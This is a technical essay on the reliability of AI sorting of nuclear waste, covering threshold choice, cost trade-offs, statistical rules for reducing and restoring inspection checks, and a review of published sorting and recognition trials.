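Nuclear engineers call this problem common cause failure. In *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), the regulator ONR tells its inspectors that adding backups does not raise reliability indefinitely, and that licensees should justify a limit on the reliability they claim. Its examples of shared weaknesses include a common power supply and a common location. On a sorting line, one faulty position sensor could make both the camera and the detector take readings too early. Designers can separate power supplies and sensors, but a steel box on the line is still a common cause of error for every device.

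The line could catch shielded items by weighing each item, because a box lined with thick steel or lead is unusually heavy for its size. If a weight check diverts 80% of the shielded items, the 22 or 23 misconsignments fall to six or seven. Improving the detector from 95% to 99% on unshielded items would leave 20 or 21. Like any extra check on the whole stream, the weight check will add to the false alarms, because it will also divert heavy LLW.

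### Choosing the operating point

The operating point is usually a threshold, and the line flags any item that the AI component scores above it. The table gives invented results for the example line at four thresholds, from highest to lowest.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 190 | – |
| Lower | 50 | 700 | 10 |
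| Very low | 25 | 2,500 | 72 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,500 | 280 |

The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as one miss costs more than the extra false alarms needed to avoid it. If a false alarm costs £2,000 in storage and disposal and a misconsignment costs £200,000, one misconsignment costs as much as 100 false alarms. At these costs, and with no check after the AI component, the very low setting is best, because it adds 72 false alarms for each miss avoided, whereas flagging everything would add 280. The total cost is £10 million at the very low setting, compared with £20.4 million at the original setting.

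A detector on the whole stream changes which threshold setting is best. If it catches 95% of the misses, one in 20 becomes a misconsignment, so an average miss costs £10,000, as much as five false alarms, and the original setting is best. If half the misses are shielded items, 22.5% get through and an average miss costs as much as 22.5 false alarms, so the lower setting is best, assuming the shielded share stays the same at every setting. An operator therefore needs to know how well the detector performs on the AI component's misses to choose a sensible threshold.

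The same rule can apply to single items. With these costs and no later check, the line should flag any item with more than about a 1% chance of being ILW, since 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 200,000) is roughly 0.01. This works only if the score is a real probability. NCC Group warns that an AI component's confidence value is at best an approximation and should not be read as a probability or used in reliability calculations. It is safer to count misses and false alarms at each setting, using items whose true category is known.

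The best setting also depends on how common ILW is. In a vault where only 100 items in 10,000 are ILW, moving from the original to the lower setting would add about 53 false alarms for each miss avoided, instead of 10. An operator who moves to a new vault should therefore repeat the calculation.

These calculations are purely financial, and where safety is at stake, UK law requires more than breaking even. False alarms can also do harm. NCC Group notes that operators may come to ignore a sensor that raises many of them, even when an alarm is genuine. At the very low setting, only 16% of flagged items are ILW, compared with 68% at the original setting.

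### What each control catches and costs

**Referral to a person.** The line can send items with scores near the threshold to an operator. If 40 of the AI component's 100 misses are among 600 referred items, operators review 15 items for each miss they could catch, before allowing for their own errors. The other 60 misses have scores far from the threshold, so no referral rule based on the score will find them. NCC Group sees this as a general weakness of monitors that depend on the component they are supposed to check. An operator who has only the camera image cannot see inside a steel box, so the review station should also show the item's weight and gamma reading.

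**Full or sampled assay.** An assay is a more thorough measurement of an item's radioactivity. Assaying every accepted item can catch mistakes the sorting system made with high confidence as well as doubtful ones, but at an assumed ten minutes each, 9,410 items would take about 65 days of continuous work. Assaying one in ten would take less than a week but would find only about two of the 22 or 23 ILW items that got past the gamma detector in the shielded case. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate the error rate, but it would miss most of these items unless finding one makes the operator re-measure the rest of the batch.

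**Limits on throughput or item type.** Halving throughput halves the number of misconsignments per year but leaves the error rate per item unchanged, unless the slower belt gives the detector time for a better reading. Excluding a difficult type of item can achieve much more. Excluding closed containers would cut the 22 or 23 misconsignments to two or three. If this also excluded 300 harmless LLW boxes, treating them as ILW would cost £600,000, compared with £4 million for the 20 misconsignments avoided. The NDA similarly limited Auto-SAS to "specific radioactive waste material" in its tender notice on Contracts Finder (2024).

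A person or device other than the AI component has to enforce such a limit, for example the worker who lifts the waste out or a weighing station. NCC Group advises against relying heavily on software designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by adding lights and monitoring the light level. It also notes that tight limits reduce the benefit of using AI. A line that accepts only clean, familiar fittings will be safe but may not save much money.

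Holding accepted items before dispatch gives slower checks time to produce results while the waste is still on site, but the hold itself detects no errors. On a line that sorts 10,000 items a year, a four-week hold keeps back about 720 accepted items. If engineers find in the third week that the gamma detector has lost its calibration, they can re-measure those items without asking a disposal site to retrieve them. The hold takes up floor space, and people working near the waiting containers may receive some radiation dose.

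**Packaging that can be reopened** makes a misconsignment easier to correct but no less likely. During early operation, a site could bolt down container lids and postpone compacting the waste or filling the containers with cement grout, because removing a single item afterwards is very difficult. Loose waste takes up more space, and workers have to handle each container twice. If easier correction reduced the cost of a misconsignment from £200,000 to £50,000, the best operating point for a line with no detector after the AI component would move from "very low" to "lower". The saving applies only to correction and does not reduce any dose a worker received before anyone noticed the mistake.

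### What design flexibility means in practice

An operator can change some parts of a control from a desk and can change others only by rebuilding a radioactive plant.

| Control | What the operator can adjust later | What construction largely fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point and referral | Threshold, range of scores referred | Camera positions, space for items awaiting review |
| Gamma detector and assay | Share of items measured, time per reading | Which items can reach the instruments, shielding around them |
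| Limits on items | Belt speed, list of accepted types | Size of openings, route for rejected items |
| Hold before dispatch | Length of the hold | Capacity of the holding area |
| Packaging | When to compact or grout | Container handling and reopening equipment |

Putting the gamma detector on a lane that only flagged items use would be the most expensive mistake, because no setting could then make it measure the accepted items. Designers should therefore build for the strictest arrangement they expect to need.

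If operators later measured only one accepted item in ten, the example line would need about 1,530 readings per 10,000 items, and a detector sized to measure all 10,000 would stand idle most of the time. Equipment inside the sorting cell may also become radioactive waste. If the plant may never need an instrument, it seems better to leave floor space, power and cable openings for it than to install it in advance.

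Storing extra data costs little and lets engineers evaluate changes before making them. If the line keeps the AI component's score for every item as well as its label, engineers can calculate how many misses and false alarms a different threshold would have produced among items whose true category is known. If they also keep the images, they can run a retrained model on past waste before letting it sort anything, although they still need fresh items to certify it.

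Settings that are easy to change also need protection, because someone under pressure to clear a backlog could raise the threshold in seconds. Licence Condition 22, which ONR lists in its guide on redundancy, requires nuclear site licensees to control any change to existing plant that may affect safety. A threshold that determines how much ILW leaves the site as LLW should surely count as part of the plant.

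## Rules for deciding when a control can be reduced

Change control procedures specify who may relax a check, but not how much evidence they need first. Factory inspectors, statisticians and software engineers have all worked on how much evidence is enough. Below, the check is usually an assay of items that a sorting line has accepted as LLW, and an error is an ILW item among them.

### Acceptance sampling

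In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan, now called CSP-1, for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector begins by examining every item. After a set number of items (i) pass in a row, the inspector examines only a fraction (f) of them. As soon as one of those is defective, the inspector resumes examining every item.

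Suppose i is 300, f is one in ten, and 0.5% of the accepted items are ILW. The chance that any given 300 items are all clean is only 22% (0.995^300), so the operators usually have to restart their count several times. They assay about 700 items on average before they get a clean run. They then let about 2,000 items through, assaying 200 of them, before they find the next ILW item. That makes 900 assays for every 2,700 items, so the operators still assay a third of the stream. For a contamination rate p, the general formula is

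share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The operators would assay more as contamination rises, from 11% of items at 0.05% contamination to 98% at 2%.

With these settings, the remaining contamination averages at most 0.37% if the operators remove every ILW item they find. This average is highest when the incoming rate is about 0.7%, because a dirtier stream keeps the operators on full inspection. Quality engineers call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. Shankar and Mohapatra's *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* provides tables for choosing i and f to meet a given limit.

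A limit of 0.37% may be fine for light bulbs, but it would allow 37 ILW items in every 10,000 accepted. To lower the limit to one in 10,000 while still sampling one item in ten, the operators would need a clean run of about 11,000 items. The example line processes only 10,000 items in total, so it would never accept enough to leave full inspection.

The limit also depends on what *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) calls statistical control, meaning that every item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Vault waste is unlikely to meet this condition. In a bad case, 300 clean items from one skip would end the full inspection just as a skip full of ILW arrived. If operators then assayed one item in ten at random, nine ILW items would get through on average before they found one. If this pattern kept repeating, contamination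 would be 9 in 310, or 2.9%, about eight times the supposed limit. The same paper derives limits for modified versions of the plan that do not assume control, which makes those versions a better starting point for waste.

For goods that arrive in batches, ISO (1999), the international standards body, describes a scheme with three levels of inspection in its standard 2859-1. Poor results move the inspector from normal to tightened inspection, or stop sampling altogether, and good results allow a move to reduced inspection if the responsible authority agrees. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the counts that the related American standards use:

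| Present level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 batches in a row pass | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |
| Normal | 2 of 5 batches in a row fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row without leaving this level | Inspection stops |

Operators can relax inspection after ten good batches and restore it after one bad batch. That asymmetry suits nuclear waste, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many items they assay per batch. If they assay 50 items from each batch of 500 and fail the batch if any is ILW, ten passes give 500 assays with no ILW. The upper bound on contamination is then 0.6%, or about 56 ILW items in the example line's accepted stream. A stream with 0.1% contamination would pass ten batches in a row 61% of the time.

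ISO intends its scheme mainly for a series of batches long enough for the switching rules to work. The example line would produce about 19 batches of this size, so the operators would spend at least half the run qualifying for reduced inspection.

### Looking at the results more than once

A site could instead reduce a control once the 95% upper confidence bound on the AI component's miss rate falls below a target such as 1%. But the confidence level is correct only if the operators chose the sample size beforehand.

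Suppose the operators test 299 ILW items, find a miss, and extend the test to 473 items, where one miss is allowed. If the component fails again, they extend the test to 628 items, where two misses are allowed, and then to 773, where three are. A component that misses 1% of ILW has about a 5% chance of passing at each of these sizes but about an 11% chance of passing at one or more of them, and it would eventually pass if the operators kept extending the test.

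The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets operators check the result after every item. The operators choose an unacceptable miss rate, say 1%, and a good one, say 0.1%, and keep a running score that starts at 1. Each time the AI component flags an ILW item, they multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a good component is slightly more likely to flag one. Each time it misses one, they divide the score by 10. If they certify the component when the score reaches 20, they need 332 flagged items with no misses, and each miss adds about 254 to that number. Wald's full test also has a lower limit at which the operators reject the component.

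If the true miss rate is 1%, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because each item leaves its expected value unchanged (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.009 ≈ 1). A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the miss rate is higher than 1%, the score's chance of growing that much is even smaller.

Confidence sequences apply the same idea to every possible miss rate, so operators do not have to name a target in advance. They give an upper bound that operators can recalculate after each item, with at most a 5% chance that it ever falls below the true rate. In one simple version, the bound after n items without a miss is about 4.5/n instead of 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 450 ILW items instead of 299. The extra items seem worthwhile in early operation, when managers will look at the results every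 week anyway.

Neither method deals with clustered waste, because the fair-game argument requires an unacceptable component to have at least a 1% chance of missing each new item, whatever happened with earlier items. Once the component has flagged the first of 50 nearly identical fittings, the other 49 will raise the score even though the operators learn very little from them.

### What a clean record predicts

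These tests estimate a rate, but the site also needs to know how likely the next batch of work is to go without an error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered that for someone who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for a time T without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

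T / (T + t).

A system that has sorted a run of items without error has only an even chance of sorting another run of the same length without error. For a 95% chance, the next run can be only a nineteenth as long, which is 526 items after an error-free run of 10,000.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report this pattern in tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the system's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

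The target of zero misconsignments has the same difficulty. On the example line, it means an error rate of about one in 200,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this from operation alone would take 600,000 items without an error, or sixty years at 10,000 items a year. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for the UK nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. They say this brings back the need for separate safety mechanisms, which on a sorting line are the gamma detector and the weight check.

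Everyone has some beliefs about a system before a trial starts, but an observer who is very confident after a short trial must have been very confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people could argue about how to represent ignorance, but say that no choice would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from an estimate of how many faults the software contains. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of remaining undiscovered after a time T, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λT). Faults with a high λ have probably gone by then, and faults with a low λ do little harm. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. For N faults,

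failure rate ≤ N / (eT).

On a sorting line, a fault could be a kind of ILW item that the AI component always misses. If there are 20 such kinds, and operators have assayed every accepted item among the first 10,000 sorted, the bound is 20/(2.718 × 10,000) misses per item, or about seven misses in the next 10,000 items.

The bound assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that a correction does not change how often the other faults cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of data. In an experiment with three programs and 31 known faults, most times to failure were longer than the bound predicted, though a faulty correction made one much shorter. Some telephone switches did more than ten times better than the bound, then got worse when engineers installed them at new sites. For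 most realistic software, the bound should be pessimistic by less than a factor of ten.

The third assumption is the least likely to hold for AI. Retraining a model to recognise crushed fittings can change how it classifies intact ones, and nobody can count a neural network's faults the way programmers estimate faults per thousand lines of code. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that bad corrections matter little in the long run, but a vault may be empty before their long-run argument applies. The theory fits better if operators respond to a miss by excluding that kind of item from the line, because this leaves the model unchanged.

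Changing the mix of inputs also resets the bound. When software enters a new mode of use, its running time in that mode is effectively zero, however long it has run in others. The same would apply to a sorting line that moves to a new vault.

### Starting small and building confidence

Operators rarely need to show that a system will be safe for its whole life before they start using it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of an airliner. Aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million times, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand flights. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

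*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how fast such an expansion can go. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. The conservative version needs only some of this information, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10^−3", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It then fills in the rest in whatever way gives the most pessimistic answer.

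In the simplest case, the engineers state only how likely they think it is that the system has no dangerous fault. Suppose they say 90%, and the line then handles 1,000 items without a misconsignment. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10% is that the line has a fault that misconsigns about one item in 2,700, because such a line could easily handle 1,000 items without an error but would probably make one in the next 5,000. Even on this assumption, the probability of no misconsignment in the next 5,000 items is 94%, compared with 17% for an observer who started with no opinion.

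Most of that difference comes from the 90%. Bishop and colleagues list how much prior confidence the engineers need in order to be 95% sure of the next period:

| Length of the next period compared with the clean record | Prior confidence needed that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| A twenty-fifth | 7% |
| A fifth | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

A step that is short relative to the record needs little prior confidence, but one 100 times as long as the record depends almost entirely on it. Length here means the amount of work, not calendar time, so if a site doubles the line's throughput, the same record covers half as many months.

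Engineers' prior confidence has sometimes been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini later added the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, where they argue that risk assessments should allow more explicitly for the chance that the original safety assessment was wrong.

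AI sorting has a more basic problem, because nobody believes that the AI component is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect complex machine learning to be fault-free either, but they think it plausible for a very simple safety monitor in a controlled environment. On a sorting line, only the later controls could plausibly be fault-free, and even a gamma detector that was working perfectly could miss a radioactive source in a lead-lined box.

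The engineers could instead claim that the error rate is below some small figure, such as one misconsignment in 1,000 items. But the conservative method would then never predict a rate lower than that, even after a billion items sorted without error. To justify a lower prediction, the engineers would need other evidence, such as seeded tests or measurements of the detector.

The method also assumes that errors are independent and that the work stays the same. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the first assumption and finds, surprisingly, that confidence can rise closer to certainty after some failures than after none. A likely reason is that a perfect record could also come from tests that were all much alike.

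*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised confidence only from 84% to 90%, and more old evidence would have added little. Even that increase depended on assuming that the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios than the old one. An operator moving to a new vault would have to show something similar about the waste. There is also little work on systems like the AI component itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the application of conservative Bayesian inference to two-way classifiers preliminary.

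In the simplest version of the method, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a safe system should have had no mishaps. They also warn that repairs to a machine learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement, so a site should not restore its earlier confidence just because engineers have retrained the model.

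### How fewer checks weaken the evidence

All these methods depend on someone finding the errors, which becomes less likely when the site reduces its checks. Suppose 0.1% of accepted items are ILW. If operators assay every accepted item, they find the first ILW item after about 1,000 items on average. If they assay a random 5%, they find it after about 20,000 accepted items, which takes two years on a line that accepts 10,000 a year. For a 95% chance of finding at least one at that sampling rate, the line would have to accept about 60,000 items, which takes six years.

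The site's records would look better in the meantime. With full assay, the operators find ten ILW items a year and remove them all. With 5% assay, they find one every two years on average, and about 61% of years have none. A manager comparing the annual counts would see an apparent 95% improvement, although the AI component would be no better and nine or ten ILW items a year would now be leaving the site.

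Reducing the checks also weakens Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, because faults go unnoticed for longer. Assaying only 5% of items raises the bound for the line with 20 kinds of missed item from about seven misses in the next 10,000 items to about 147.

If operators assay a random share r of the stream, each ILW item has a chance r of being found, so on average 1/r − 1 ILW items leave before the operators find one. The level of contamination affects how long it takes to find one, but not this average.

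| Share of accepted items assayed | ILW items that leave before the first find, on average | Items accepted by then, at 0.1% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 100,000 |

A site can set a minimum check rate, the share of accepted items it keeps checking however good the results are, by deciding how many ILW items it could tolerate losing before it notices a problem. If it could tolerate losing four, the minimum is 20%, or 25% if the assay recognises only 80% of ILW. A site that can tolerate none has to keep assaying everything, or have another control that stops the items the AI component misses.

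Holding accepted items before dispatch makes a lower assay rate easier to defend. Suppose the operators assay one item in ten, contamination is 0.5% and the hold contains 720 items. By the time they find one ILW item, they will have missed about nine others, of which about three will still be in the hold.

Seeded items can replace some of the lost evidence, because they work equally well whatever share of the accepted stream the operators assay. But operators cannot seed a kind of item they don't know is in the vault, so some random checks have to remain.

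### One change at a time

The order in which a site reduces its controls affects what it can learn. Suppose it wants to stop human review of doubtful items and also cut assays from 100% to 5% of items. With full assay, the operators might find five ILW items per 10,000 while the review is running and 15 after it stops, which is a clear sign that the review was useful. If they cut the assays first, they would expect to find only 0.25 and 0.75, and the most likely count is zero with or without the review. The site should therefore test removing the review while it still assays every item, and cut the assays last.

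Changing several controls at once also makes the cause of a problem hard to find. If a site raises the AI component's threshold and speeds up the belt in the same week, and misses then double, its engineers will not know which change to undo.

Two controls can also catch the same errors. A reviewer and a weighing station might both catch the same heavy steel boxes, so removing either one alone in a trial would lead to no extra misconsignments. If an operator then removed both controls because of those two trials, every such box would get through. After removing one control, the site needs a new trial before it removes the other.

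Each reduction also makes the next one slower to justify. Suppose a site requires 95% confidence that contamination is below 0.1% before each reduction, and its managers look at the results as they come in. By the 4.5/n rule, each reduction then requires about 4,500 clean assays.

| Share assayed during the step | Accepted items needed | Time at 10,000 items a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,500 | 5 months |
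| 50% | 9,000 | 11 months |
| 20% | 22,500 | 2 years 3 months |
| 10% | 45,000 | 4 years 6 months |

These are the best cases. A stream with only 0.02% contamination would have a 41% chance of producing 4,500 clean assays in a row. Reducing from full assay to 50%, then 20%, then 10% would take more than three and a half years without finding any ILW, and by then the vault might well be empty. For a single vault, planning for one or two reductions may be more realistic than planning for a gradual descent to a very low rate.

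### Reversal triggers

Under Dodge's plan, one defect restores full inspection. A sorting site has to choose its own trigger for reversing a reduction, based on how often it is willing to react to a stream that has not become worse. For a line that accepts 10,000 items a year and assays 5% of them, the chances of setting off a trigger are as follows.

| Contamination | Chance of finding at least one ILW item in a year | Chance of finding at least two |
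|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% |

Waiting for two finds before acting avoids most interruptions when contamination is low, and still detects a rise to 1% in nearly every year. But on average 38 ILW items would have left unassayed by the second find, compared with 19 by the first. A process meant to have no misconsignments should therefore act on the first find.

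Before the site relaxes a control, it should write down what will trigger a return to the full check. After a find, people under pressure to keep the line running will have reasons to treat it as an exception, such as an unusually dirty fitting or a detector that was due for calibration. They may be right, but the site should restore the full check first and consider those explanations later, when it decides whether to relax the control again.

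Some triggers can apply before any ILW turns up in the accepted stream: the AI component misses a seeded item, the operators skip some of the random assays, or the site starts on a vault that the trial did not cover. Skipped assays are easy to overlook because a month without assays produces no finds, just as a month of perfect sorting would.

Whoever defines a trigger also has to specify which control operators should restore, how far back they should re-measure accepted items, and who may relax the control again. If engineers retrain the model after a trigger occurs, the count of clean items should restart from zero.

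Restoring a check requires the equipment and staff to carry it out. A site that has sold its second assay instrument and reassigned its operators may have to stop the line to return to full checking. Sites should therefore either keep the equipment and staff or agree in advance to stop the line if full checking has to resume.

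## Controlled trials of sorting machines and of the people who check them

The rules for reducing a control depend on real error rates, but most of the rates used so far are invented. Developers have published many trials of nuclear sorting machines, but these trials did not measure how often ILW ends up in the LLW container. Psychologists have measured how often people miss rare objects, which matters for any line where a person checks the AI component.

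### The UK competition and its demonstrators

The UK's sort-and-segregation competition began in July 2020 with written proposals. In September 2021 the organisers gave Atkins, Barrnon, Cavendish Nuclear, Createc and Veolia Nuclear Solutions up to £900,000 each to build demonstrators. Atkins, now AtkinsRéalis, and Createc later formed the joint venture that is building Auto-SAS.

Each demonstrator had to sort a mixed pile of non-radioactive waste. The organisers wanted more recycling, fewer containers and less hazard to people. They did not list a low miss rate among their aims, and the piles contained no real intermediate-level waste for a demonstrator to miss.

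Veolia's entry has the most detailed public account. In *A Framework for Real-Time Autonomous Robotic Sorting and Segregation of Nuclear Waste*, Poozhiyil, Argin and colleagues (2025) describe how they automated Dexter, a robot arm that people normally operate remotely. They trained its AI component on more than 400 scans of about 130 kinds of object common at nuclear sites. The arm lifts an object, turns it to three angles so that the AI component can average its predictions, and puts it on a tray for intermediate-level waste, low-level waste or recycling.

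The team had no radioactive objects to test, so their software assigned each object a random level of radioactivity and simulated what a gamma detector in the robot's hand would read. This could show whether the system matched a reading to the right object in the pile, but not whether a real detector would pick up a source inside a steel casing. Because the levels were random, the test also couldn't show whether an object's type is any guide to its radioactivity.

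Poozhiyil and colleagues report several successful sorting experiments but no error rate for sorting. In one demonstration, an operator had to take over because an object was too big to move into the scanning position. The team did measure the arm's average position error, which was below 0.7 cm, and found that a container it packed with 40 items was 44% empty.

The companies' own accounts are less specific. Veolia Nuclear Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear* claims good performance "even on previously unseen items" but gives no figure. It says 80% or 90% accuracy might be acceptable in other waste businesses, but nuclear waste needs much higher certainty. ONR's sorting tool currently detects about 80%.

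*Making nuclear decommissioning safer with AI*, by Faculty, the AI company that worked on Dexter, emphasises that a person takes over when the robot cannot decide. Faculty says experts from the NDA and Sellafield were impressed that the robot never got stuck. The handover does not help with items that the robot confidently misclassifies.

Another UK developer, Innovative Physics, promises "fewer mis-sorts" in its slides *From Waste Chaos to Compliance*. The slides give no error counts for either the machine or the people it would replace. The company sensibly proposes quarantining uncertain items after testing properties such as density and magnetism.

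No sorting error rate appears to be public for any of the five demonstrators or for the trials at Oldbury. In the remote-handling trial that Government Technology describes, people make the sorting decisions. Until Auto-SAS handles radioactive waste, any error rate will reflect how well its cameras, software and robot work, but not how well it measures the waste in the vaults.

### What recognition studies have measured

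Academic researchers have published error rates, but mostly for recognising objects in images. In *Self-supervised cross-modality learning for uncertainty-aware object detection and recognition*, Mehboob, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise ten kinds of object in heaps of mock-up nuclear waste. They labelled 300 images of each kind by hand for training and kept another 100 of each for testing. The model found 81% of the objects, and about 85% of its labels were correct.

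The average combines very different detection rates for different objects. The model found 98% of bottles but only 66% of gloves, 64% of plastic pipes and 53% of metal objects. Even the result for bottles is uncertain, because two misses in 100 give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the miss rate.

The test also used equal numbers of each kind of item, which no vault holds. If 70% of the items in a vault were metal objects and the other nine kinds shared the rest equally, the same model, finding each kind at the same rate as in the test, would find only about 62% of the items.

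*A study on object recognition using deep learning* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) reports a far better result: 99.67% accuracy on 21,521 images, or about 71 errors. But the images came from video of people sorting waste, and successive frames of a video can be almost identical. If frames from the same few seconds went into both the training set and the test set, many test images would have been nearly the same as images used in training. The test set is exactly a quarter of the 86,084 images in the dataset, which would fit a simple split of one pool. Some images showed only hands or an empty view, with no waste to classify.

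*Computer Vision for Low-Level Nuclear Waste Sorting* (2025), a peer-reviewed review, summarises two other studies with comparable figures. Shaukat and colleagues (2016) classified simulated decommissioning waste, and Arhipov and Fomin (2022) compared seven image-recognition models.

| Study | What the model had to tell apart | Number of images or objects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaukat and colleagues | Eight kinds of part, including bolts, nuts and rings | 86,400 in total | About 98% correct |
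| Kim and colleagues | Vinyl, rubber, cotton, paper, hands only, empty view | 21,521 for testing | 99.67% correct |
| Arhipov and Fomin | Materials such as glass, metal, paper and wood | 15,038 in total | 87.6% for the best model, 91.6% for three combined |
| Mehboob and colleagues | Ten kinds of object in cluttered heaps | 1,000 for testing | 81% found |

Arhipov and Fomin combined the three best-scoring models. If they chose them using the same images on which they reported 91.6%, that figure is probably a little too high.

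In every row, a correct answer means identifying the right object or material. The figures do not measure whether an item was ILW, so they cannot be converted into a miss rate. Mistaking a plastic pipe for a pipe joint does no harm if both belong in the same container, but these studies count it the same as mistaking the holder of a radioactive source for ordinary scrap, which could cause a misconsignment.

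An operator also cannot easily compare suppliers. According to the same review, almost all datasets of nuclear waste are confidential for security and regulatory reasons. Each developer therefore tests its model on its own images, and an independent team cannot run two models on the same set.

### Trials on ordinary waste

Recyclers can test on real waste without radiation protection. *Towards open and scalable AI-powered waste detection*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports mean average precision on footage from a real industrial waste stream. This composite score also depends on how accurately a model locates each object. An older model scored 24.2 out of 100, and the best newer model scored 51.6 after training on the same kind of footage. Although 51.6 is not a miss rate, it is far below the 98% and 99.67% from tidier tests, even though the model was tested on waste from the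 plant it was trained for.

*ConvoWaste* (2023) describes a machine that sorts waste into six categories. Its developers tested the model on 50 images per category. It correctly classified 88% of the electronic waste images, 92% of the medical waste images and 96% of the organic waste images, its best category. The paper gives 98.3% when it compares the machine with earlier work. That figure must come from a different test, because an average of the six categories can't be higher than the best one.

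Medical waste is the closest of these categories to ILW, because putting it in the wrong bin could hurt someone. Four errors in 50 items give an upper bound of about 17% on the error rate for medical waste, but a buyer who relied on the 98.3% accuracy figure would expect an error rate below 2%.

A robot can also fail after its AI component has worked correctly. *Autonomous detection and sorting of litter using deep learning* reports the success of a litter-collecting robot's grip separately from its choice of bin. When its developers tested it on nine cluttered scenes of six objects each, the robot dropped only one object.

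Recyclers and nuclear operators also judge success differently. *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (2016) lists purity among the aims of a waste-sorting robot because impure material may be impossible to sell. Purity is the opposite of stream contamination, so a recycling plant's claim of 99% purity would be little help to a nuclear operator estimating how many ILW items the machine would find.

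### Why a result on a test rig may not hold in the plant

Test rigs usually make sorting easier than it is in practice. In *Development of a small batch flexible station for packaging waste sorting*, researchers placed cans, plastic bottles and drinks cartons on a belt by hand, with gaps between them, which they say imitates a machine that would separate the items first. This is a fair test of the robot, but a vault operator who buys the robot without the separating machine will be giving it a harder task.

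Objects in a heap partly hide one another. In *Toward Robotic Nuclear Decommissioning*, Joo (2025) addresses this problem by classifying objects from partial three-dimensional scans. A robot that lifts each item before deciding how to sort it, as Dexter does, can avoid some of the difficulty, but tangled items may still come up together, and the gripper covers part of the object.

Lighting and camera angle can also change the result. Kiyokawa, Katayama and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic Waste Sorter with Agile Manipulation and Quickly Trainable Detector*, warn that a model may perform worse if objects look different in the recycling factory than they did in training. Their method for reducing this difference improved detection of cans and bottles. They tested it in an indoor experimental workplace, so it is unclear whether the improvement would be as large in a working factory.

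Radiation in nuclear plants can also damage sensors and put speckles on camera images. Veolia Nuclear Solutions found that software could remove this noise with little effect on distance estimates. Recognising small objects may be harder. *Enhancing image quality and anomaly detection for small and dense industrial objects* (2025), which concerns nuclear fuel recycling at the French company Orano, notes that it is difficult to remove noise while keeping fine detail. A plant that tests noise removal only on large objects could miss this problem.

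Rare items are the hardest to plan for. The 2016 study of cluttered piles describes real waste as having a "long tail", meaning that many kinds of object turn up only occasionally and some are completely unexpected. A kind of object that makes up one item in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000 items (0.999^1,000).

Operators can estimate how much of this tail their trial has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, uses the kinds that appeared exactly once:

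chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / items in the trial.

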